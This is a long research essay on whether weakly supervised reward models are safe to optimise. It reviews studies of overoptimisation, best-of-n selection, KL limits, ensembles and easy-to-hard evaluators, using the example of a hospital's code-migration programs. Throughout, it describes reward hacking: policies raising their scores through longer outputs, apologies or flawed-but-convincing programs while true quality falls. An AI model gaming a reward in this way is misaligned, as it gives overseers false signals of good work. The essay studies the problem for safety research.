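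Plain training on weak labels might also fail to make good use of a concept the student already has. The agents' PGR of 0.97 suggests this, since the human researchers reached 0.23 with the same student and supervisor. Le and colleagues found something similar when they froze their trained Llama reward models and fitted a simple classifier to the internal representations, using true labels from HelpSteer3. The classifier was right 75.2% of the time with the anchored model and 71.1% with the plainly trained one. They did not report the same test on the original model, so plain training may have damaged useful representations, or anchored training may have improved them.

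## Whether an accurate reward model is safe to optimise

Most results on weakly supervised reward models are accuracies on existing replies, so they don't test step 4. Optimisation causes its own preference shift, because the policy's outputs change while the reward model's training data stay fixed.

### A 98% accurate reward model that picks bad programs

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy's parameters.

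Suppose 1% of the programs the hospital's policy writes have a flaw that makes them look excellent. The reward model ranks every flawed program above every sound one and makes no other mistakes. A random pair contains one flawed and one sound program with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%, so the reward model's pairwise accuracy is about 98%, far above what reward models usually achieve on human preferences.

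Best-of-n returns a flawed program whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. To see the effect on quality, suppose the true quality of sound programs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a flawed program has quality −3.

| Programs sampled (n) | KL divergence from the original policy | Chance of choosing a flawed program | Average true quality |
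|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63% | −0.98 |

Selection helps at first because most small samples contain no flawed program, and the reward model correctly picks the best program from those samples. Once a sample exceeds about ten programs, the growing chance that it includes a flawed one outweighs the benefit of having more sound programs to choose from. The average score of the chosen program rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice that the chosen programs were getting worse on average.

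The KL column shows how far selection has moved the outputs away from the original policy. If a share u of the policy's outputs score below a given output, best-of-n makes that output n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs. Over those outputs, log u averages −1/n, so without ties the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms.

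The ratio also shows when a low average error is good enough. Best-of-n never makes an output more than n times as likely, so if the reward model's scores are wrong by ε on average over the original policy's outputs, they are wrong by at most nε on average over the selected outputs.

More generally, suppose a developer considers every policy that makes no output more than C times as likely as before, and picks the one with the highest average score. The regret is the true reward lost by not picking the best policy in this group. It is at most 2Cε, because the reward model can undervalue the best policy by at most Cε and overvalue the chosen one by at most Cε. Without a limit on C, low average error doesn't guarantee low regret. However small ε is, the reward model can be badly wrong about sufficiently rare outputs, and a policy may learn to produce only those. Pairwise accuracy is even less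 informative, because it doesn't measure the size of the errors.

Accuracy can also depend heavily on where the test pairs come from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model entirely on existing replies from the UltraFeedback dataset. It judged 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs generated by the policy it was going to train. Another reward model, trained entirely on that policy's outputs, judged 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback and poorly on the policy's own outputs tended to cause reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores without doing what its developers want.

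### How true quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality through training takes more human verdicts than researchers can easily collect, so the team replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They used these scores to label the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the smaller models and recorded how the gold reward changed.

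Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Measured from the original policy's average, the gold reward R closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The fitted constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a describes how fast optimisation improves the outputs at first, and b how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. The second formula can't hold very close to the original policy, where its slope would be infinite.

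For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. Halving b doubles the peak reward and moves the peak to a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples. A modest improvement in the reward model's robustness can therefore mean that best-of-n would need an impractical number of samples before the gold reward declined. The team had chosen the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

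Larger reward models were safer to optimise. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while b fell smoothly as they grew, so the peak came later and higher. More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes were hardly better than chance. Four passes through the same data did no better than one, but four times as much data helped substantially.

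The experiments also gave weak evidence that reward models of different sizes withstand optimisation equally well if they have the same error on held-out pairs. This gives step 4 some support, because among reward models that learned from the same source of labels and were tested on pairs from the policy itself, those that predicted better were also better targets for optimisation.

Random errors alone would not explain the decline. Suppose a score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true reward on average, so average quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary replies that longer answers are better, and continue to reward length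 after it has stopped helping.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

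Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They start from the fact that the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean when N is large. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different outputs. If a share p of these could answer a given prompt, the labels help the developer choose among about 2pM candidates.

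They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The bound holds however the developer uses the labels. It assumes that true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve, and that nobody used the rewards to choose which pairs to compare. The team also show that a suitable choice of comparisons and starting policy achieves a gain within a constant factor of the bound for large enough datasets. Developers should therefore let K grow in step with log(pM). With a smaller K they forgo improvements that the data could support, and with a larger one they risk overoptimisation.

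Extra data brings slow returns under this rule. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 22%.

To test the prediction, the team used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of truth and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They found the highest true reward each could reach when choosing among up to 8,192 replies. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0%, so the results hardly distinguish between them. Both did far better than a linear fit in M, which explained 57.1%. The team simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing replies and did not train a policy.

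The theorem covers a judge who makes random mistakes as described by the Bradley–Terry model, but not one who consistently prefers tidy documentation to working programs.

### Accurate rankings that teach slowly

An accurate reward model can also fail because its scores give the policy too little to learn from. Razin and colleagues proved three theorems about this for policy gradient methods, the reinforcement learning algorithms that RLHF normally uses, assuming exact gradients and infinitesimally small training steps. The important quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely the scores differ across outputs the policy is likely to write.

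The most general theorem covers any policy that generates one token at a time. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The constant depends on the size of the increase, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum output length and how strongly the network responds to changes in its parameters.

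The remaining theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every output to every prompt. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, and a reward model that misranks almost every pair but makes it rise quickly. The accurate model can give nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to write, and very different scores only to outputs it almost never writes. The inaccurate model gives one good output a much higher score than anything else, and training succeeds in a time inversely proportional to how often the starting policy writes that output. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because one that trains a given policy quickly can be arbitrarily slow with a different policy that rarely writes the outputs whose scores differ.

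These results are about speed, so they don't show that accurate reward models are dangerous. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. But in an experiment that trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were compressed into a narrow range did worse than several much less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With enough training, gains from imperfect reward models level off sooner and can reverse.

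### Errors that training may never find

Best-of-n exploits a reward model's mistake as soon as one of its samples triggers it. Policy gradient training is slower to find rare mistakes because an output affects training in proportion to how often the policy writes it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses this to argue that many reward errors are harmless.

Suppose a reward model is wrong only about a certain set of outputs. For a simple policy with one prompt and exact gradients, the team prove that the errors change the probability of any group of outputs by at most ε up to training time T, provided that the starting policy writes outputs from the set with probability no greater than

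2ε / (Δ exp(10 B² T)).

Here Δ is the largest error and B is the size of the largest vector the policy uses to represent an output. If Δ and B are both 1 and ε is 0.01, errors must be rarer than about one output in a million at T = 1, and rarer than one in 24 billion at T = 2. The proof therefore does not cover a flaw in 1% of programs, and any guarantee it gives weakens quickly as training continues. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so more common errors may still have no effect on real training.

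Shang and colleagues also describe reward model errors that help training. A policy that often writes mediocre programs and seldom writes excellent ones can settle on the mediocre ones, because they earn reward more often. A reward model that scores mediocre programs too low can keep the policy from settling on them and speed up training, even though the same error can lower pairwise accuracy.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a better policy

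Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to performance under mild selection. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark where they mostly had to pick the one correct reply out of four. Each reward model then chose the best of 16 replies on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Average benchmark scores correlated with average task results at 0.87.

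The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The team trained the same policy against 17 different reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a version trained with direct preference optimisation averaged 60.3. Decent reward models, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all brought the policy to about 60.3. Some reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy. These started from a different base model than the policy, or learned from different prompts than reinforcement learning used. One likely reason for the contrast is that best-of-16 can make an output at most 16 times as likely, whereas reinforcement learning has no such cap.

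Other comparisons agree that accuracy on existing pairs can be misleading.

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.
- In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models with comparable accuracy on three benchmarks trained the same policy. The score rose steadily in both cases, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.
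- Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models. They tried ignoring ranking errors that their theory considers unlikely to do harm, which usually made accuracy a better predictor. Even so, its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model's susceptibility to exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score. A policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score by writing longer outputs, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept lengths much more stable.

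A benchmark closer to the intended use can predict policy quality better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also claims a much higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks have. Each result comes from the team that built the better-performing benchmark, so independent tests would make both more convincing. Such a benchmark also requires someone who can label it correctly, and the hospital has no one who can do that for programs its staff can't understand.

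### Limiting the optimisation

A defender of step 4 can reply that developers don't have to optimise without limit, since the usual RLHF recipe already includes a KL penalty.

A KL limit protects less than it may seem to, because it restricts the average change in the outputs' probabilities and not the change in any single one. In the example with a 1% flaw, a policy can write flawed programs half the time at a KL divergence of 1.6, which is less than that of best-of-16. At a divergence of log 100, or 4.6, it can write only flawed programs. If the flaw were 10,000 times rarer, appearing in one program in a million, writing only flawed programs would take a divergence of 13.8, which is just three times as much.

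Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without it had the same gold reward, although the team warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. Stopping early is useful if developers know when to stop, but they cannot tell from the score, which keeps rising after true quality has peaked. Aouad and colleagues give a rule for how the limit should grow with the amount of data, but developers still have to find the right limit for a particular reward model.

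### Making the reward model harder to exploit

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree, for example by using the lowest of their scores. If each of five reward models independently overrated 1% of outputs, all five would overrate only one output in ten billion. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such ensembles, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced overoptimisation. In one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on the same weak labels are likely to share the judge's biases, in which case even the lowest score is misleading.

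Developers can also reshape the scores so that a policy gains little extra reward from very high ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that do this with the logarithm of the sigmoid function when combining several rewards. With this function, raising a score from 0 to 2 adds 0.57 to the reward, but raising it from 2 to 5 adds only 0.12. Reshaping a single reward this way doesn't affect best-of-n, because the outputs stay in the same order. The survey recommends combining reshaped rewards with limits on how far the policy can move. Both are needed because a reshaped reward still fails under unlimited optimisation, and limiting optimisation doesn't make an unreliable reward reliable.

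*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes adapting the reward model as the policy changes. In one example, a reward model had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The policy's internal activations on overoptimised replies looked very different from those on normal ones, so the method feeds information about the policy's internal states to the reward model during training. This could help detect a new way of earning high scores. But an unusual activation pattern doesn't show whether the output is worse, since a better way of writing programs might also look unusual.

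### Weak labels and fresh labels

Weak supervision adds a source of error that these experiments mostly leave out. Gao and colleagues measured the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, and they acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people want would cause further overoptimisation. At the hospital, the reward model may predict the judge's preferences incorrectly, and the judge may also prefer the wrong program.

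Some mistakes in weak labels are especially easy to learn. In a test on benchmark questions, Burns and colleagues mislabelled the longest examples, keeping the error rate equal to an ordinary weak supervisor's. Students trained on these labels began to reproduce the errors much sooner than students trained on ordinary weak labels. If a reward model learned a similar mistake about long programs, a policy could exploit it just by changing the length of its output.

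Burns and colleagues left open how well a weakly supervised reward model withstands optimisation, as did Leike in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Le and colleagues' later best-of-four test applies only light optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 0.64. In the example with a 1% flaw, best-of-four still improves quality considerably.

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and retrain before each one, the total gain is

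k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k).

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, a single stage gives a gain of 1.23 and two stages give 2.61. This calculation assumes that distances add across stages and that a and b stay the same. For a and b to stay the same, each new reward model must be as good a guide to the new outputs as the previous one was to the old.

Retraining therefore depends on the judge again. The judge has to recognise the failures that the last reward model missed, in programs that training has selected for their high scores. If the hospital's judge also prefers the flawed programs, the new labels will reinforce the reward model's mistake.

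## Experiments that train a generator from weak supervision

Some studies use a reward signal learned from limited supervision to train a policy or select among its outputs, then evaluate those outputs. Studies in mathematics and programming check the outputs against known answers or tests. Studies of chat assistants usually use another model to score the outputs, so their results depend on the accuracy of that model's scores.

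### Evaluators trained on easier problems

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used competition mathematics to test a version of the plan Leike described to Filan, in which a reward model trained on easy tasks supervises a policy on hard ones.

Their problems come in five levels of difficulty. The team used solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, which they call easy, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. For the policies, they finetuned the 7-billion and 34-billion parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics, on solutions to easy problems. On the same problems they trained evaluators, reward models that assess single solutions instead of comparing two. One kind predicts whether the final answer is correct, another whether each step is correct, and a third predicts both.

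An evaluator can improve a policy's answers without changing the policy. In weighted voting, the policy writes many solutions to a problem, the evaluator scores each one, and the answer with the highest total score is chosen. In one level-5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the task is to find how far it goes in 90 seconds. The wrong answer of 36 metres, which comes from confusing hours with seconds, appeared in 139 solutions, while the correct answer of 10 metres appeared in 99. The evaluator gave the wrong solutions low scores, so their total was 11.3, compared with 23.7 for the correct ones.

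On 500 test problems from all levels, the larger policy reached 52.5% accuracy with weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem. Without an evaluator, taking the most common of 256 answers gave 46.0%. Weighted voting had a larger advantage over plain voting on hard problems. The smaller evaluator also improved the larger policy's results, so an evaluator can help a policy several times its size.

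Weighted voting did better than best-of-n, and Sun and colleagues suspect that best-of-n suffered from overoptimisation. Under best-of-n, a single bad solution wins if it gets the top score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer, so several solutions that agree on another answer can outweigh the bad one. But voting requires many outputs to share a short final answer, which the hospital's migration programs would not do.

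For programming problems, the team used best-of-n with an evaluator trained only on introductory exercises. For each of 300 interview-level problems, the evaluator chose among 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter policy. The chosen programs passed every test on 10.7% of the problems. Random choice would have achieved about 5.3% and perfect choice 18.3%, so the evaluator achieved roughly two-fifths of the possible improvement on problems harder than those it was trained on.

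### Comparing evaluators with generators

Re-ranking helps most on hard problems, so Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalise to them better than generators do. But training the generators only on easy problems did not reduce their performance on hard ones. The table shows how many of the 262 hard test problems the 7-billion-parameter policy solved, with counts calculated from the reported percentages. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, and people labelled the steps. ChatGPT wrote the solutions in MetaMath, and an automatic procedure labelled the steps.

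| Training | Hard problems solved (PRM800K) | Hard problems solved (MetaMath) |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on solutions at all levels | 26 | 36 |
| Finetuning on easy solutions | 32 | 39 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on correct final answers at all levels | 28 | 35 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on correct final answers to easy problems | 37 | 40 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all problems, with the evaluator's scores and the easy answers | 39 | 42 |

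Reinforcement learning in each case used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is standard in RLHF. Training with the evaluator gave the best result in both columns, better even than training on the true answers to hard problems. One likely reason is that a policy that solves about one hard problem in eight usually gets no reward for its final answer, whereas an evaluator can still favour solutions with better steps. This fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that a policy learns slowly when its outputs get nearly equal rewards.

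However, when the evaluator's scores and the hard questions were added, the generator solved only two more hard problems than it did with reinforcement learning on easy answers, a difference that could be chance. Most of the progress was on easy problems, where the number solved with PRM800K rose from 67 to 108 out of 238.

Optimising against the evaluator could also make the policy worse. The team tried an iterative form of DPO, in which the policy writes new solutions, the evaluator ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. With MetaMath, the policy solved 39 hard problems before this training. It solved 42 after practising only on easy problems, but 28 after practising on hard ones too.

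The team decided when to stop each run by measuring accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems from all five levels. This presumably required correct answers to hard problems, which a developer in the simulated situation would not have. Without them, the developer would find it harder to stop training before the policy began to exploit the evaluator.

The study is good evidence for step 4 in a limited setting, because optimising against a learned evaluator improved the outputs as measured by an independent standard. It is little evidence for step 3, since the team assumed that the labels on easy problems were high quality. The hospital could use the same design if its staff can judge short scripts reliably, but the evaluator would then have to extend that judgement to programs thousands of lines long, a much bigger change than from level 3 to level 5.

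### An assistant trained without human preference labels

If a strong model can already identify good outputs, its developers might not need a weak supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), pretrained models label their own training data. The paper describes this as a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation that ignores the weak supervision.

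Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that fit together. It gives a set of labels the score

U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where P is the pretrained model's probability for label yᵢ on example xᵢ, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, as it could if one concept explained them all. The second penalises labels that conflict, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Without this penalty, the method could score well by giving every example the same label.

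The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises, and occasionally if U falls, so that it doesn't get stuck on early mistakes.

On a public set of chat comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on ICM labels agreed with the majority of four people 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the same model trained on individual human annotators' labels. The method fails when people want something the model has no reason to expect. When the team constructed pairs of poems in which the better one was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. At the hospital, labels that consistently favoured tidy documentation could be as coherent as those that favoured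 working programs.

The team then trained a complete assistant. The pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which output in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The team trained one reward model on these labels and a second on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. They then trained one policy against each reward model for 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the final outputs.

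The two assistants scored about equally on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The experiment fully tests step 4 at the scale of a commercial model, but the result depends on the Opus reward model.

That dependence calls for caution. On existing pairs, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average. It also led on a set of difficult chat comparisons called Chat-Hard, where it was right 66% of the time and most of the other reward models the team tested were close to guessing. Yet on Chat-Hard prompts, the policy trained with ICM labels improved 2.5 times as fast as the one trained with human labels. Perhaps accuracy on those pairs is a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy, as Malik and colleagues found for some highly ranked reward models. Alternatively, the Opus reward model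 may share preferences with the unsupervised one, which also comes from a Claude model. Careful human evaluation of the outputs could help distinguish these explanations.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the same approach to moral judgement. ICM labelled 4,000 examples, and a first reward model trained on them labelled the remaining data. A final reward model trained on the full set then guided reinforcement learning of an assistant. The study repeated the process with human labels and compared the assistants by how often each one's replies won comparisons. It presents the results as a sign that the approach can improve alignment without extra human labels. Moral questions have no answer key like those in mathematics, so whoever decides these comparisons must already have good moral judgement.

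### Weighting labels by the weak model's confidence

A weak supervisor's mistakes may matter less if the student learns mainly from the labels the supervisor is most confident in. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested this using reward models with 125 million and 500 million parameters as supervisors. Each supervisor learned from 30% of a human-labelled dataset and then labelled the other 70%. Students with up to 14 billion parameters trained on those labels.

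The student learned with DPO. If the supervisor gives its preferred reply a probability p of being better, the method multiplies the loss on that pair by

weight = 2p − 1.

A pair has no influence if the supervisor is undecided (p = 0.5). A 65% preference has a weight of 0.3, and a 90% preference has a weight of 0.8.

The supervisors agreed with the human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Nevertheless, students trained on their weighted labels often did better than students trained on human labels for the same pairs. The measure of quality was the share of prompts on which an existing reward model scored the student's reply above that of the finetuned model from which DPO training began. These are the results, in per cent, for the Qwen students on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness:

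| Student's parameters | Human labels | Weak labels | Weighted weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 53.4 | 55.8 | 63.3 |
| 3 billion | 66.0 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| 7 billion | 71.1 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| 14 billion | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 |

The advantage over human labels shrinks from 9.9 points for the smallest student to 1.8 for the largest, and for the largest student the weighting makes the result slightly worse. This is not encouraging, because the method would have to work for students far more capable than their supervisors. Students from another model family, OPT, show no steady trend on the same data, although on summaries their advantage also disappears at the largest size. Each figure comes from a single training run.

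The comparison with human labels is further complicated because, before DPO, each student learned to imitate the replies its own supervisor preferred. If each student is compared with its own starting model, a student that began by imitating worse replies has an easier baseline to beat. Afzali and colleagues similarly warn that larger students have less room to improve on their stronger starting models.

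Confidence weighting could improve training by reducing the influence of close comparisons, where human labels are also noisy. It could also push the student towards obvious features, such as length or a polite refusal, that both the small supervisor and the scoring reward model favour. Either effect could raise the scores, so the scores can't be used to tell them apart. If the hospital's judge is most confident when one program has much tidier documentation, weighting by confidence will make the policy's mistake worse.

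This experiment is close to the reduction because a weaker model's imperfect preference labels train a stronger generator. But the weak model learned from people who could judge the replies, and its labels were compared with theirs. The study is therefore better evidence for using a small model to save on annotation than for using one to supervise outputs that nobody can judge.

### Training on the weak model's text or its changes

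Some methods do without preference labels and learn from text that weaker models write. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) extends weak-to-strong training in this direction with three or five weak models. In its simplest baseline, every weak model writes an answer and the student learns to predict each answer one token at a time:

loss = Σᵢ λᵢ × (average over the tokens of answer i of −log P(next token)).

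Here λᵢ is the weight of weak model i, and P is the student's probability for the next token that model wrote. In classification, a yes-or-no label can be right even if the supervisor could not have produced the output, but a written answer reflects all of the weak model's limitations. This loss does not reward the student for writing a better answer than the ones it was shown. Methods for combining labels may not carry over to generation either; the study could use one of them, FlyingSquid, only in its classification experiments because it works on binary labels.

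*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tries to get better text from the weak model, which has 3 billion parameters. It compares the model before and after preference training and, during generation, favours tokens that the training made more likely. A student with 7 or 8 billion parameters first imitates these replies, then trains with DPO on pairs with the weak model's reply as preferred and the student's own as rejected.

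These pairs rely on the same idea as DPO, that the log of the ratio between a reply's probability after training and before it acts as an implicit reward. The method's replies should have a higher implicit reward on average than the student's. However, that reward reflects what the weak model learned, so if the student already writes better programs than its supervisor, the pairs will sometimes label the better program as the worse one.

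The study reports an average improvement of about 16.5% over the original models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. The new method did better on these benchmarks than several others, including imitation of the weak model, DPO on weak preference labels, and the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. These results support choosing the weak model's text carefully, but they again use a model's judgment as a proxy for the quality of the replies.

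Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use the implicit reward without having the student imitate any weak text. They start with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that has improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. The student writes its own solutions, and the reward for each token is the logarithm of how much more likely the token became for the small model. A penalty of strength α keeps the student near its starting point. In the ideal case, the best policy is

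π\*(y|x) ∝ π_S(y|x) × [π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x)]^(1/α),

where π_S is the original student, and the ratio compares the small model after and before its training. Suppose this training made one solution four times as likely relative to another. With α = 1, the student's preference for it also becomes four times as strong, and with α = 2 it doubles.

Learning from how training had changed the small model worked much better than learning to match its outputs. A 7-billion-parameter student initially solved 56.7% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, while the trained small model solved 51.3%. Matching the small model's outputs lowered the student's accuracy to about 50%, while learning from the changes raised it to 63.1%. A 4-billion-parameter student that had started at 72.5% reached 77.6%.

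Training the small model and transferring its changes also gave better results than training the 7-billion-parameter model directly for the same number of reinforcement learning steps. The small model's 1,500 steps took about half as long as the larger model's, and the transfer added about four hours.

The implicit reward can still be overoptimised. In some runs a higher reward coincided with lower accuracy, and training on longer responses moved one student further in the rewarded direction but lowered its accuracy from 48.8% to 45.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the two versions of the small model become unreliable guides late in a long response, where the text is unlike what they would write. This would be a serious problem for programs many thousands of lines long.

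The experiment shows that a less capable model can supply a reward that improves a more capable policy, as measured by correct answers. However, the small model had learned from problems with checkable answers, so its training signal was reliable even though its limited ability made its supervision weak. The hospital has no equivalent set of checked migration programs for training a small model.

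### Comparing the routes on the same tasks

Each study compares some of the routes on the same task, but scores from different studies are not comparable because the models, prompts and measures all differ.

| Study | Routes compared | Check on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Finetuning on solutions, re-ranking, PPO, iterative DPO | Known answers |
| Wen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with human or self-generated labels | Another reward model |
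| Afzali and colleagues | DPO with human, weak or weighted weak labels | Existing reward models |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Imitating weak text, DPO on weak labels, contrastive generation | Language model as judge |
| Feng and colleagues | Imitating the weak model, direct reinforcement learning, transferring its changes | Known answers |

The two studies with known answers suggest that a signal about which outputs are better can improve a policy more than examples to imitate can, as the reduction predicts. Both studies also depended on correct answers, either to label the easy problems or to train the small model.

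The chat studies used less reliable labels, or no human labels, but measured success with another model. None of the five studies trains a policy against a reward model that learned from a weaker judge's mistaken preferences and then checks the policy's outputs against known answers. Researchers could run such an experiment by replacing the correct labels in the mathematics study with a weak model's judgements and hiding the true answers until training had finished. They would then have to decide when to stop training without those answers, as the hospital would.

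## Whether the judge can tell which output is better

In the mathematics experiments, researchers could check a policy's outputs against known answers. The reduction is meant for tasks without an answer key, where it starts from a judge's verdict on which of two outputs is better. In many tasks, evaluating work is easier than producing it, which is the usual reason for trusting that verdict, but developers need more from a judge than this general advantage over the writer.

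### Why comparing is often easier than producing

Some problems have solutions that are hard to find and quick to check. The satisfiability problem, for example, is to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible settings, and no known method avoids an impractically long search in the worst cases. But anyone can check a proposed setting by reading through the formula once. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike notes that most computer scientists believe a large class of problems has this property.

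Leike argues that judging is also easier than doing in less formal activities. Football spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. He also points to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each), yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

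That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, which may not identify correct research.

For language model outputs, the main support is an informal estimate that Leike draws from the InstructGPT work in a footnote to *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. It implies that people who could write answers only as well as a given model could still usefully judge a model with 100 to 1,000 times as much pretraining compute.

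The footnote gives no method or margin of error. The estimate covers one pool of generalist workers and the prompts that customers sent to an early OpenAI service, so it may not apply to specialists or long programs. If the team measured quality by the labellers' own preferences, it would have counted any mistake the labellers consistently made as good judgement.

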